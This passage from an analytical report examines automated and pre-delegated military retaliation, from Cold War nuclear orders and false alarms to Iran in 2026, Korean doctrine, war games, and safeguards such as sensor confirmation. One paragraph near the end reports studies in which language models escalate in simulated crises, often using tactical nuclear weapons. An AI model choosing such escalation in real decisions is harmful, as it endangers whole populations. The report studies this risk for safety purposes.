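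The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* describes a two-part trigger for Strategic Air Command, which controlled most of the country's nuclear bombers. An approved procedure had to confirm a nuclear attack on the United States, and the commander had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs. The actions he could then take are still classified.

A broken link would have been a very poor trigger by itself. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific forces as a consultant around 1960, later wrote that their headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day. He also said that the Pacific commander had passed similar authority down to subordinates, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If contact failed that often, almost all the protection against a mistaken response came from the requirement to confirm an attack and from the commander's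 own judgement.

Some forces could also turn back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to warn crews on retaliatory missions that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the first American intercontinental missiles entered service in the same year as the detailed instructions.

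Since the instructions were secret, they mainly ensured that American forces could retaliate after losing contact with the president. The documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

By 1968 Johnson's advisers were worried about how large the response would be. A declassified record of a White House meeting that October describes standing instructions for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack on the United States left the president dead or missing. This applied even if the attack was small or accidental. The response could have been far larger than the attack, and one of the two countries might have had nothing to do with it. Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response against only one of them and ruled out a nuclear response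 to a conventional attack.

### Cuba, October 1962

Early in the Cuban missile crisis, both Washington and Moscow tightened their control of nuclear weapons. On 22 October, before announcing that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba, Kennedy asked for a special order telling the crews of American nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy not to fire without his permission, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. The Joint Chiefs thought their existing orders were clear enough, but an official told Kennedy that the European war plan called for nuclear war in response to such an attack, and Kennedy insisted on the new order. That night Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, told his commander in Cuba, General Pliyev, to prepare to resist an American attack with everything except his nuclear weapons.

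Neither government had the same control over air defence. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane flew over eastern Cuba. Soviet crews had orders to fire if the Americans attacked, and many officers expected an attack within hours. One of Pliyev's deputies, General Grechko, could not reach him and ordered a missile battery to fire. It destroyed the plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Moscow had not ordered this, and Malinovsky afterwards told Pliyev that his men had been too hasty.

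The Americans had also planned for this event. On 23 October Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a missile brought down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the site that had fired it. Kennedy kept the final decision for himself, and the defence secretary could make it only if the president was unavailable and the hostile act was clear. When the news arrived on the 27th, several advisers wanted to carry out the plan, but Kennedy decided to wait. If the response had been automatic, American aircraft would have bombed Soviet soldiers that afternoon for something Khrushchev had not ordered. We cannot know how Khrushchev would have responded.

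The loss of the plane also made a settlement more urgent. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that American generals were pressing for retaliation and that time was short. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The episode resembles Trachtenberg's account of 1914, in which military danger pushed leaders towards negotiation while also making war more likely. It also fits Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, although neither leader had planned the shooting.

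The dispute over the tactical nuclear weapons is about what would have happened in an invasion. Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred warheads for short-range weapons, unknown to the Americans planning to invade. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, said at a conference in Havana in 1992 that Pliyev had held authority to use some of them against a landing. Mark Kramer replied in 1993 that Pliyev had no such authority during the crisis, citing Moscow's orders of 22 and 27 October. James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch maintained that the danger had been real.

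The written orders and the unsigned draft that would have delegated the authority both support Kramer. But the crews didn't need codes to fire, and the U-2 incident is a reason to doubt that every officer would have waited for permission under attack. If Pliyev had advance authority, it was secret, so it didn't deter anyone.

### Two false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, reported the alert as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the sensors.

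Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. His first reason depended on what an opponent would probably do, which the sensors could not measure. An opponent could have exploited this rule of thumb by opening with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command centres.

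The Petrov case is good evidence that the warning system could fail, but weaker evidence of how close the failure came to causing a war. Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing one, but he had no authority to launch anything, and his task was to judge the warning and pass it on. If he had confirmed the warning, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide, though they might have had the same doubts. The story also relies heavily on his own recollections.

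On 8 January 2020 a similar mistake went uncorrected. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 took off from Tehran just after 6 a.m. An air-defence operator in the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from Iran's regular army, mistook the plane for a hostile target and fired two missiles, killing all 176 people on board.

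According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved the missile launcher and failed to realign it, so the system's reading of the plane's direction was off by 107 degrees. The operator's message to his command centre did not get through. A senior commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Official procedure required him to hold fire unless he had permission. If this account is accurate, nobody had formally delegated the decision to him, but he treated the failure to get through as permission to fire. In 2021, investigators from Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, found no evidence of a deliberate plan. They blamed Iran's senior officials for leaving the airspace open.

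The condition for acting without a check, *p*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*C*, can be applied roughly to this decision. Suppose a real cruise missile would have killed 20 people, waiting would have made it impossible to stop, and a check would certainly have identified an airliner. Counting only lives, firing at once was justified if

20*p* > 176(1 − *p*)

or *p* > 90%. A single radar track near a busy civilian airport could not justify that much confidence, even on a night when the operator expected an attack.

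### Iran, March 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. One struck housing for foreign workers and injured one person, according to The Jerusalem Post. Oman was an unlikely target because it had mediated three rounds of nuclear talks between Iran and the United States just before the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*.

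That day the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that what happened in Oman "was not our choice", according to Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that units were following "general instructions". He also called them "independent and somehow isolated", according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), and said the government had already told the armed forces to choose their targets carefully.

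Araghchi had linked this to Iran's doctrine of "mosaic defence". The doctrine lets local commanders make battlefield decisions if an enemy disrupts or destroys the central leadership, according to The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026). Killing the leadership should therefore do less to stop the fighting. On 17 March Israel said it had killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and a commander of the Basij militia, according to Michigan Public's *Israel says it killed two top Iranian commanders in targeted strike* (2026). Three days later Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were still dealing with missile attacks, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Iran's forces could continue without many of their leaders, although it isn't known how many of the attacks local commanders ordered.

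Dispersed command makes it easier to continue firing and harder to stop, because a few units acting alone can continue a war. Suppose 30 units can act alone, and enemy strikes have a 90% chance of silencing each one. The chance that at least one keeps firing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Now suppose the government orders a ceasefire, and each unit has a 90% chance of receiving the order and obeying it. The chance that at least one keeps firing, and so breaks the ceasefire, is again about 96%.

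Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, may have run into this problem. He said in a televised message that the leadership had agreed on Friday 6 March to stop attacking neighbouring countries and had told the armed forces. The National reported that dozens of attacks on Gulf countries followed, including three attempts to hit a Saudi oilfield the next morning.

The units may instead have been obeying someone in Tehran other than the president. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) describes a split between leaders who wanted to de-escalate and hard-liners who wanted to keep fighting. Araghchi blamed Donald Trump, who had called the Iranian president's message a surrender, for ending the attempt at de-escalation, but that can't explain attacks that came before Trump spoke.

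The statement about Oman may also have been an excuse. Iran had good reason to avoid blame for attacking a mediator, and its foreign minister could deflect that blame by saying that units had acted alone, whether or not that was true. Later in March, Araghchi spoke as if the attacks elsewhere in the Gulf had been deliberate. He said Iran had targeted American forces "wherever" they gathered, including in hotels inside cities (Dawn, 2026). But he wasn't speaking about Oman in particular, and general instructions to attack American forces could have produced the same pattern.

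There is little independent confirmation. *Iranian military units cut off from regime leadership* (Zaken, 2026) cites unnamed diplomats in the Gulf who said that frontline units had lost contact with the leadership. The article appeared a day after Araghchi's interview, so the diplomats may have been repeating what he said. Better evidence would be intercepted orders, or records showing that units that had lost contact kept firing while units still in contact stopped.

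Even if the statement was only an excuse, it illustrates a disadvantage of publicly known delegation. When a government can plausibly blame local commanders, its neighbours can't tell whether it chose to attack them or be sure that an agreement with it will stop the next attack.

### North and South Korea

North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces sets out a much more explicit standing response. If an attack endangers the system that commands those forces, the law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. It also permits nuclear use when the leadership judges that an attack on it is imminent. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), an article on the specialist website 38 North, describes these provisions as allowing "preemptive and automatic" use and estimates the country's arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons.

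The wording about an automatic strike comes from North Korea's 2022 law, although some press reports have attributed it to the country's new constitution, which South Korea's government released on 5 May 2026. In the English text of North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, Article 89 gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and says that he "may delegate" authority over the use of nuclear weapons to a state nuclear command body. The text contains no order for automatic retaliation.

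38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) likewise reads Article 89 as giving Kim an option, and considers it "highly probable" that the article publicises existing plans for responding to war or an attack on the leadership, without changing how the nuclear forces work. Even the 2022 law leaves the mechanism unclear, since "automatically" could mean a launch by a machine or by officers who already have their orders. There is no public evidence of a machine, so pre-authorisation is the safer reading.

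South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has conventional plans for a similar emergency. One, called Kill Chain, is to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack appears imminent. Another, announced in 2016, is to strike the North's leadership in retaliation for a nuclear attack. These two plans and missile defence make up what Seoul calls its three-axis system.

Under these plans, one side's alert could set off the other's. If South Korea sees mobile launchers leaving their shelters and prepares to strike them, North Korea may conclude that an attack on Kim is imminent and prepare to fire, which would confirm the South's original fear.

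The North's rule may still deter attempts to kill Kim, because a South Korean or American leader has less reason to try if they believe that officers will retaliate after his death. But the South may find it hard not to appear to threaten him, since missiles that could hit a launcher could also hit a leader's bunker.

38 North's article on nuclear doctrine recommends that South Korea use artificial intelligence to recognise mobile launchers, so that it can strike them almost as soon as it detects them. That might destroy more missiles in a real attack. It would also leave South Korean officials less time to discover a mistake, and give North Korea a reason to disperse or fire its missiles earlier. South Korea's president and Kim can both still refuse to act, but faster sensors and earlier delegation leave them less time to do so.

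### Safety or luck?

No accident or false alarm has led to nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union joined the United States in having nuclear weapons. This may be because officers and safeguards reliably catch mistakes, or because the world has been lucky. The absence of nuclear war is poor evidence for choosing between these explanations.

If the risk had been the same each year, the chance of avoiding an accidental nuclear war for 77 years would have been as follows.

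| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without an accidental nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

Seventy-seven years without an accidental nuclear war is good evidence against a risk of 5% a year. But that record is only about twice as likely under an annual risk of 0.1% as under one of 1%. Over another 77 years, a 0.1% annual risk would mean a 7% chance of an accidental nuclear war, while a 1% annual risk would mean a 54% chance.

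These figures also depend on researchers surviving to record a failure. If an accidental war would have killed everyone who might study the question, anyone who does study it will find no such war, however high the risk was. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so this weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless.

Near-misses provide limited evidence about the risk of war because they all ended without one. Suppose there have been 20. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 82%. If each had a 5% chance, it was still 36%. The Petrov case can be read as showing that a careful officer and several further checks stood between the satellite warning and a launch, or that a launch was more likely if a less sceptical officer had been on duty, as might have happened. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what other officers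 and the Soviet leadership would have done.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Governments hide their mistakes, which makes near-misses seem rarer than they were. Petrov's alarm became public only in the 1990s, and Americans learned of the tactical warheads in Cuba thirty years after the crisis. Dramatic stories with an identifiable hero also spread more easily than alarms that a technician dismissed in a minute, so the known near-misses seem closer to disaster than they were.

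The record for conventional weapons also includes mistakes that nobody stopped. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, and an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290. Together with the shootdown of flight PS752, these cases show that trained crews sometimes fire at the wrong target under pressure. They can't be used to estimate the rate of nuclear accidents, because a nuclear launch normally requires more people and more steps.

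A complete count of false alarms, including those that officers dismissed immediately, would help. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a rare partial count in 1980. Over 18 months, the American warning system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. Four of them raised the alert level of bomber crews or missile units. That is nearly a hundred a year in one country, but the count does not measure how likely any of them was to end in a launch.

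## What do statistical studies, experiments and war games show?

Larger samples can show whether the well-known cases are typical, but most of them measure retaliation in general, recording what people decided at the time rather than what a standing response did. Only one of the studies below, a war game, let automatic military responses interact.

### Violence in 300 crises

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues analysed all 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019 for *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024), a report for US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. They divided the opening of each crisis into the challenger's triggering act, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response, and counted a response as violent if it included military action against the adversary or its proxy. They then looked for features of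 the two states that made one side more likely to answer restraint with restraint, or to back down when it met violence.

The data confirmed five of their 18 predictions. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence if the challenger had a large military budget or many allies. States were also more likely to answer restraint with restraint if they had an ally with many other allies, since such an ally has reason to fear being dragged into a war. Challengers with good human rights records were more likely to return a defender's restraint. If each prediction had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about one of the 18 would pass on average, so luck could explain one or two of the five results but probably not all of them.

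States were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low. This result matters most for standing responses, and the researchers had not predicted it. In 36 crises, the trigger, the response and the counter-response were all violent even though the participants saw little threat to themselves. Several were border clashes, such as those between India and Pakistan in 2014. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that governments hit back more freely when neither side expects a larger war. They call this finding speculative, and it needs testing on other data because they thought of the explanation after seeing the results.

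If these findings are right, leaders hesitate most when the stakes are highest. A standing order for nuclear retaliation removes that hesitation in the gravest case but does not cover border clashes.

The data can't be used to test this directly, because they don't record whether the forces that responded already had orders to do so. In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that had briefly crossed its border from Syria. Turkey had announced in 2012 that it would treat military forces approaching from Syria as threats, so its pilots were at least partly carrying out a standing response. The data would record the incident the same way if a cabinet had debated the attack for a week. Russia's leaders, who had no such rule, chose economic sanctions instead of a military reply.

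The sample also leaves out every crisis that a threat prevented. Suppose 100 potential challengers face a state with a standing response, which deters 90 of them. The state answers the other ten with violence. A second state has no standing response, faces all 100 challenges and answers half of them with violence. The data would show the first state responding violently every time and the second half the time, although the first used violence ten times and the second 50 times. A study of crises can therefore show what happens after deterrence fails, but not whether standing responses make failure less common.

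### Do both sides retaliate?

Daily records of a single conflict avoid some of these problems because they include quiet days as well as violent ones. Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Cycle of Violence?*, studied daily deaths in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from September 2000 to January 2005, during the Palestinian uprising called the Second Intifada. They tested for Granger causality, which means that knowing one side's past violence improves a prediction of the other side's violence based on that other side's own past violence. Palestinian violence predicted Israeli violence, but not the reverse. The result was the same whether they counted deaths or only recorded whether anyone had died, and however they grouped the days.

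Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher disagreed in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (2010). They too found that Israel retaliated, but they used a longer record and counted Palestinian rockets as well as deaths. They found that rocket fire rose sharply after Israeli forces killed Palestinians. The chance that Palestinians would kill at least one Israeli also rose, although the number of Israelis killed did not.

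What researchers count can explain much of the disagreement, because most rockets killed nobody. Suppose that after a killing, militants fire two extra rockets a day, and that one rocket in 500 kills someone. The extra rockets would be easy to see in the data, but they would cause only one extra death every 250 days. A researcher who counted only deaths would probably conclude that the militants had not retaliated.

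A designer could make the same mistake when estimating reaction multipliers. Suppose one side answers each attack with 1.2 times the force, and the designer concludes from the death toll that the other side doesn't react at all. The product of the multipliers is then zero, and the exchange appears safe. But if the other side's true multiplier is 0.9, the product is 1.08 and the exchange grows.

Neither study proves that one attack caused the next. If an army makes more raids when it expects more attacks, raids will predict attacks even if they don't provoke any. The studies also test retaliation in general, since neither has data on the orders given to the people who did the killing.

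### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to armed force

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, found no known case in which a state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force. The closest case was Israel's bombing of a building used by hackers from Hamas, which is not a state. Israel had given a warning, and the building was empty.

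Two kinds of research support the view that escalation is rare. Valeriano, Jensen and Maness compiled data on cyber incidents between rival states and found that rivals tended to respond only to the less serious ones, and usually in kind. In surveys by Kreps and Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage.

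Cyber operations may even calm a crisis by giving leaders a nonlethal way to respond, an effect Healey and Jervis call "pressure release". In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but let a cyber operation against Iranian computers go ahead. Iran did not respond with violence.

They doubt that it would last in a serious crisis, for three reasons. Increasingly damaging cyberattacks could start a crisis themselves. A crisis with another cause, such as a territorial dispute, could lead governments to use cyber weapons they had held back. Once war seems likely, each side may want to attack first. Many cyber weapons depend on a software flaw that the other side could repair at any time, so a government that expects to fight has a reason to use its weapon while it still works.

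The growth of the American military's central cyber force, from nobody in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, has been cited as evidence that cyber conflict is already intensifying. This evidence is weak, because the force would probably have grown anyway as computers spread. The same source offers better evidence by comparing similar attacks. Hackers broke into both main American presidential campaigns in 2008 and apparently only collected information. In 2016, Russia used the same kind of intrusion but released the stolen emails to influence the election.

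They also warn that if Americans take a cyberattack less seriously than a bombing, as the survey results suggest, an enemy in a crisis may decide that a large cyberattack is worth the risk.

Healey and Jervis's argument implies that reaction multipliers can change with the political situation. If each side answers with 0.8 times the force used against it in quiet years, the product of the two multipliers is 0.64 and exchanges fade. If both multipliers rise to 1.2 in a crisis, the product is 1.44 and exchanges grow. Estimates from quiet years would then be wrong for crises, when a military standing response is most likely to fire.

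The record of calm responses also comes from governments that had time to consider their options, since investigators often need weeks to trace a cyberattack. It is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if two automated systems retaliated within seconds.

### How much attack comes from fear?

Historians can rarely tell whether a government attacked out of fear or for gain, but experimenters can design a game in which an attacker has nothing to gain. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi paired people and gave each of them some money and a button. Pressing the button cost a player a little, cost the partner much more, and stopped the partner from pressing. Both players did best if neither pressed.

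In another version, only one of the two had a button. That player had nothing to fear, so any attack must have come from spite, curiosity or confusion. People attacked more often when their partner could attack too, and the difference measures the effect of fear. If, for example, 40% attacked when both had a button and 10% when only one did, fear would account for three-quarters of the attacks when both had one. *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studies a similar first-strike game.

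Suppose a player loses 100 by pressing and 1,000 by being attacked. A player who thinks the chance of being attacked is more than 10% does better by pressing first. The cost-loss rule applies here too, except that the partner may become more likely to attack if he thinks the player is worried.

The experiment supports Schelling's account of the nervous householder and burglar. It doesn't test automatic responses, because the players decided for themselves during the game. The first player to press also disarmed the other completely, which a first strike could not do to a country with missile submarines hidden at sea.

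In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each player chose to attack or do nothing. He ran 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Same, but players could exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

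The results don't show whether players attacked out of fear or greed, because the best outcome for any player was to attack while the others did nothing. If every player were equally likely to attack and chose independently, adding a third would raise the share of games with an attack from 65% to about 79%, because one more player might attack. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the models were much more aggressive than others, but it suggests that part of the rise with three players had nothing to do with greater fear. The drop when players could exchange messages is more interesting, because the messages weren't binding.

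### War games about drones, autonomy and hacked command systems

War games put people in more realistic situations, often with professional soldiers or officials as players, although nobody suffers the consequences of a bad decision. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared games in which an opponent shot down a drone with otherwise identical games in which it shot down a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone responded less forcefully.

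Trump's decision in 2019 fits this finding, although a single decision has many causes. Players treated the same hostile act differently depending on whether it had killed someone, and a standing response may not make that distinction. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers planned to attack any site that shot down a U-2. An automatic version of such a rule, written for aircraft in general, would treat a drone and a piloted plane alike unless its designer had included an exception.

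Lin-Greenberg's players still decided how to respond after the loss. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes the most direct test of automatic responses, a game simulating a future confrontation in East Asia between forces with many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much freedom to give these systems, and some gave them more to show resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws out his steering wheel. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

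This shows that the danger is possible but not how common it is, because another group might have chosen different settings or faced a different chain of events. Some of the escalation may also have come from the players' boldness rather than the machines' speed, if the boldest players gave their machines the most freedom.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) has a much larger sample of 580 players. The researchers varied whether a team's nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and whether the team had a cyber weapon that could disrupt its rival's system. Many strategists fear that a government with a vulnerable system would use its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. The games gave little support to this fear, but vulnerability encouraged players to delegate authority in advance or automate their response.

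Fear led players here to make arrangements that could cause an accident later, whereas in the button game it led them to attack at once. The researchers were more worried about the teams with a cyber weapon, which tended to trust it too much and to attack the rival's forces more aggressively. The two effects could reinforce each other. If one country develops a way to disable its rival's command system, the rival may pre-delegate its nuclear response, and an attempt to prevent retaliation would then be more likely to trigger it.

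Researchers have also tested language models in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a partial replication with one small model, in which telling the model to consider how to reduce risk cut its average escalation score by 57%. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises played by three newer models. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games, but only one deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found less escalation in eight models'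 answers to single multiple-choice questions. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers and nuclear use in fewer than 2%. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games averaged 16 turns, and a 2% chance at each turn adds up to about 28% over a game. None of these studies tests a standing response, because the models decide afresh each time. A fixed rule always gives the same answer, but when Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

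### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the main claims from the best supported to the least.

| Claim | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People's retaliation depends on the situation and on who was hurt, as well as on the size of the attack | Drone war games, cyber incidents and surveys, and (less firmly) the crisis data | Good |
| Fear of attack makes some people attack first | Laboratory games with small stakes | Good in the laboratory, weak for governments |
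| Vulnerable command systems encourage pre-delegation | War games with 580 players | Moderate |
| Automating a threat makes it more effective | The Schwartz-Horowitz surveys, with mixed results | Weak |
| Fast automatic systems can escalate a military crisis by accident | RAND's game, and the Flash Crash as an analogy | Weak on how often it happens |
| Standing responses make war more likely, or less likely, overall | None | None |

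The force-matching and 12-euro bargaining experiments would also rank near the bottom as evidence about governments.

The missing evidence on the last claim is hard to collect because governments keep their standing orders secret and a successful deterrent leaves no crisis to study. A war game could provide some of it by randomly assigning teams either to write a standing response in advance or to decide during the crisis. If both groups faced the same false alarms and attacks, the difference in their results would measure the effect of pre-delegation, at least among people who know they are playing a game.

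## Which safeguards keep the speed and reduce the danger?

Designers know many of the ways standing responses fail and can guard against them, though nobody has measured whether these responses make war more likely overall. Most safeguards reduce speed or deterrence somewhat.

### Blocking an attack instead of punishing it

A wrongful retaliation can start a war, but designers can largely avoid this danger by automating only the interception of attacks. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order from the crew. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land, so it doesn't waste interceptors on those heading for open ground. Opponents can try to evade or overload both systems. But after a false alarm, the interceptor usually explodes over the owner's territory or falls into the sea, which gives the other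 side no reason to retaliate.

Blocking an attack takes less information than retaliating, which requires knowing who the attacker is. Feaver and Geers point out that a network's administrators can isolate malicious code without knowing who sent it or why, and that they already have the authority to do so. Feaver and Geers expect any advance authority given to cyber commanders to be mainly for defence.

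A defence that only blocks attacks deters less than one that also retaliates, because an attacker who fails loses only what he spent on the attempt. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to him and each attempt costs 0.1. A defence that stops 80% of attacks still leaves him an average profit of 0.1 per attempt, so he keeps attacking. He gives up only if the defence stops more than 90%.

### The Patriot shootdowns

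Automated defences can also kill people on their own side. Patriot is an American system that fires interceptor missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did damage, according to Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a committee that advises the Pentagon. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

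These two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The mistakes were a large share of engagements because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements.

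In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces this mismatch to the system's origins. Hawley, an army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from an engineer that the automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

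After the first shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the Patriot launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18. The check failed because the same command both prepared the launchers and let them fire. A safer design would require a separate command to fire.

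The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Hawley notes that waiting for approval is often too slow against a ballistic missile, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting, so the restriction did no harm.

People make the same kind of mistake without automation. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack on 2 March 2026. All six crew members survived. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot probably made the decision.

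### Can a strong defence encourage attack?

A defence that never hurts anyone can still make war more likely if it protects its owner from retaliation. Suppose A and B each have 100 nuclear missiles, and A can intercept ten. If B attacks first, 90 missiles get through, so the defence makes little difference. But if A attacks first and destroys 90 of B's missiles, A can intercept all ten that remain. B may therefore see A's defence as preparation for a first strike, and respond by building more missiles or planning to launch at the first warning.

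This was a main reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. It also fits O'Brien's view that Russia designed its newest nuclear weapons mainly to get past American defences.

The objection is much weaker for a gun that protects one ship. Iron Dome is harder to judge. It may make Israeli leaders more willing to attack, because they have less to fear from rockets fired in reply. But fewer rockets kill anyone, which may also make leaders more willing to hold back. Players in the drone war games responded less forcefully when nobody had died. No good evidence shows which effect is stronger.

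### Confirming the trigger

Requiring two sensors to agree before the system responds can greatly reduce false alarms. In this report's first example, a single sensor gives a false alarm on 2% of quiet days. If two such sensors make independent errors, they will both give a false alarm on only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of quiet days.

| Rule | Attacks detected | Quiet days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
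|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 81% | 0.04% | 95% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 97% | 0.12% | 89% |
| Two sensors, with a quarter of each one's false alarms due to a shared cause | 81% | 0.5% | 61% |
| Two sensors, opponent fakes one signal on a tenth of quiet days | 81% | 0.24% | 78% |
| Two sensors, opponent fakes both signals on a tenth of quiet days | 81% | 10% | 8% |

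Requiring two sensors to agree nearly doubles the misses, from 10% to 19%. It also lets an opponent prevent the response by destroying either sensor. Adding a third sensor solves both problems, but it requires more equipment and causes a few more false alarms.

Most of the gain from a second sensor disappears if both sensors can fail together. In the fourth row, something like sunlight on clouds sets off both sensors on one quiet day in 200, which makes joint false alarms about 13 times as common as they would be if the sensors erred independently. If an opponent can fake both signals, the second sensor adds almost nothing, because about 7% of alarms would be genuine with just one sensor that he spoofed equally often.

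The sensors should therefore detect different things. American missile warning uses satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that later detect the missile itself. A fault in one is unlikely to affect the other, and an opponent would have to fool each one separately. But the radars detect the missile several minutes after the satellites detect the launch, so waiting for confirmation leaves less time to decide.

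Two image-recognition programs may be less independent than they seem. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that specially designed false data could fool the neural networks then in wide use, and that there was no known solution. If two such programs share this weakness, one false image may fool both.

A human check can fail in the same way. An operator who sees only the computer's conclusion has no independent evidence to check it against, and may accept it out of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Patriot's operators had learned in training to trust its software, and they had little other information. The system for identifying friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board found that air-defence units were far from sharing radar tracks reliably.

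### Responding with less, later or not at all

Even with good sensors, a mistaken attack will sometimes get through and trigger a response. The simplest way to keep the exchange from growing is to respond with less force than was received, little enough that the product of the two sides' reaction multipliers stays below 1. However, an opponent who can bear the smaller response may keep attacking.

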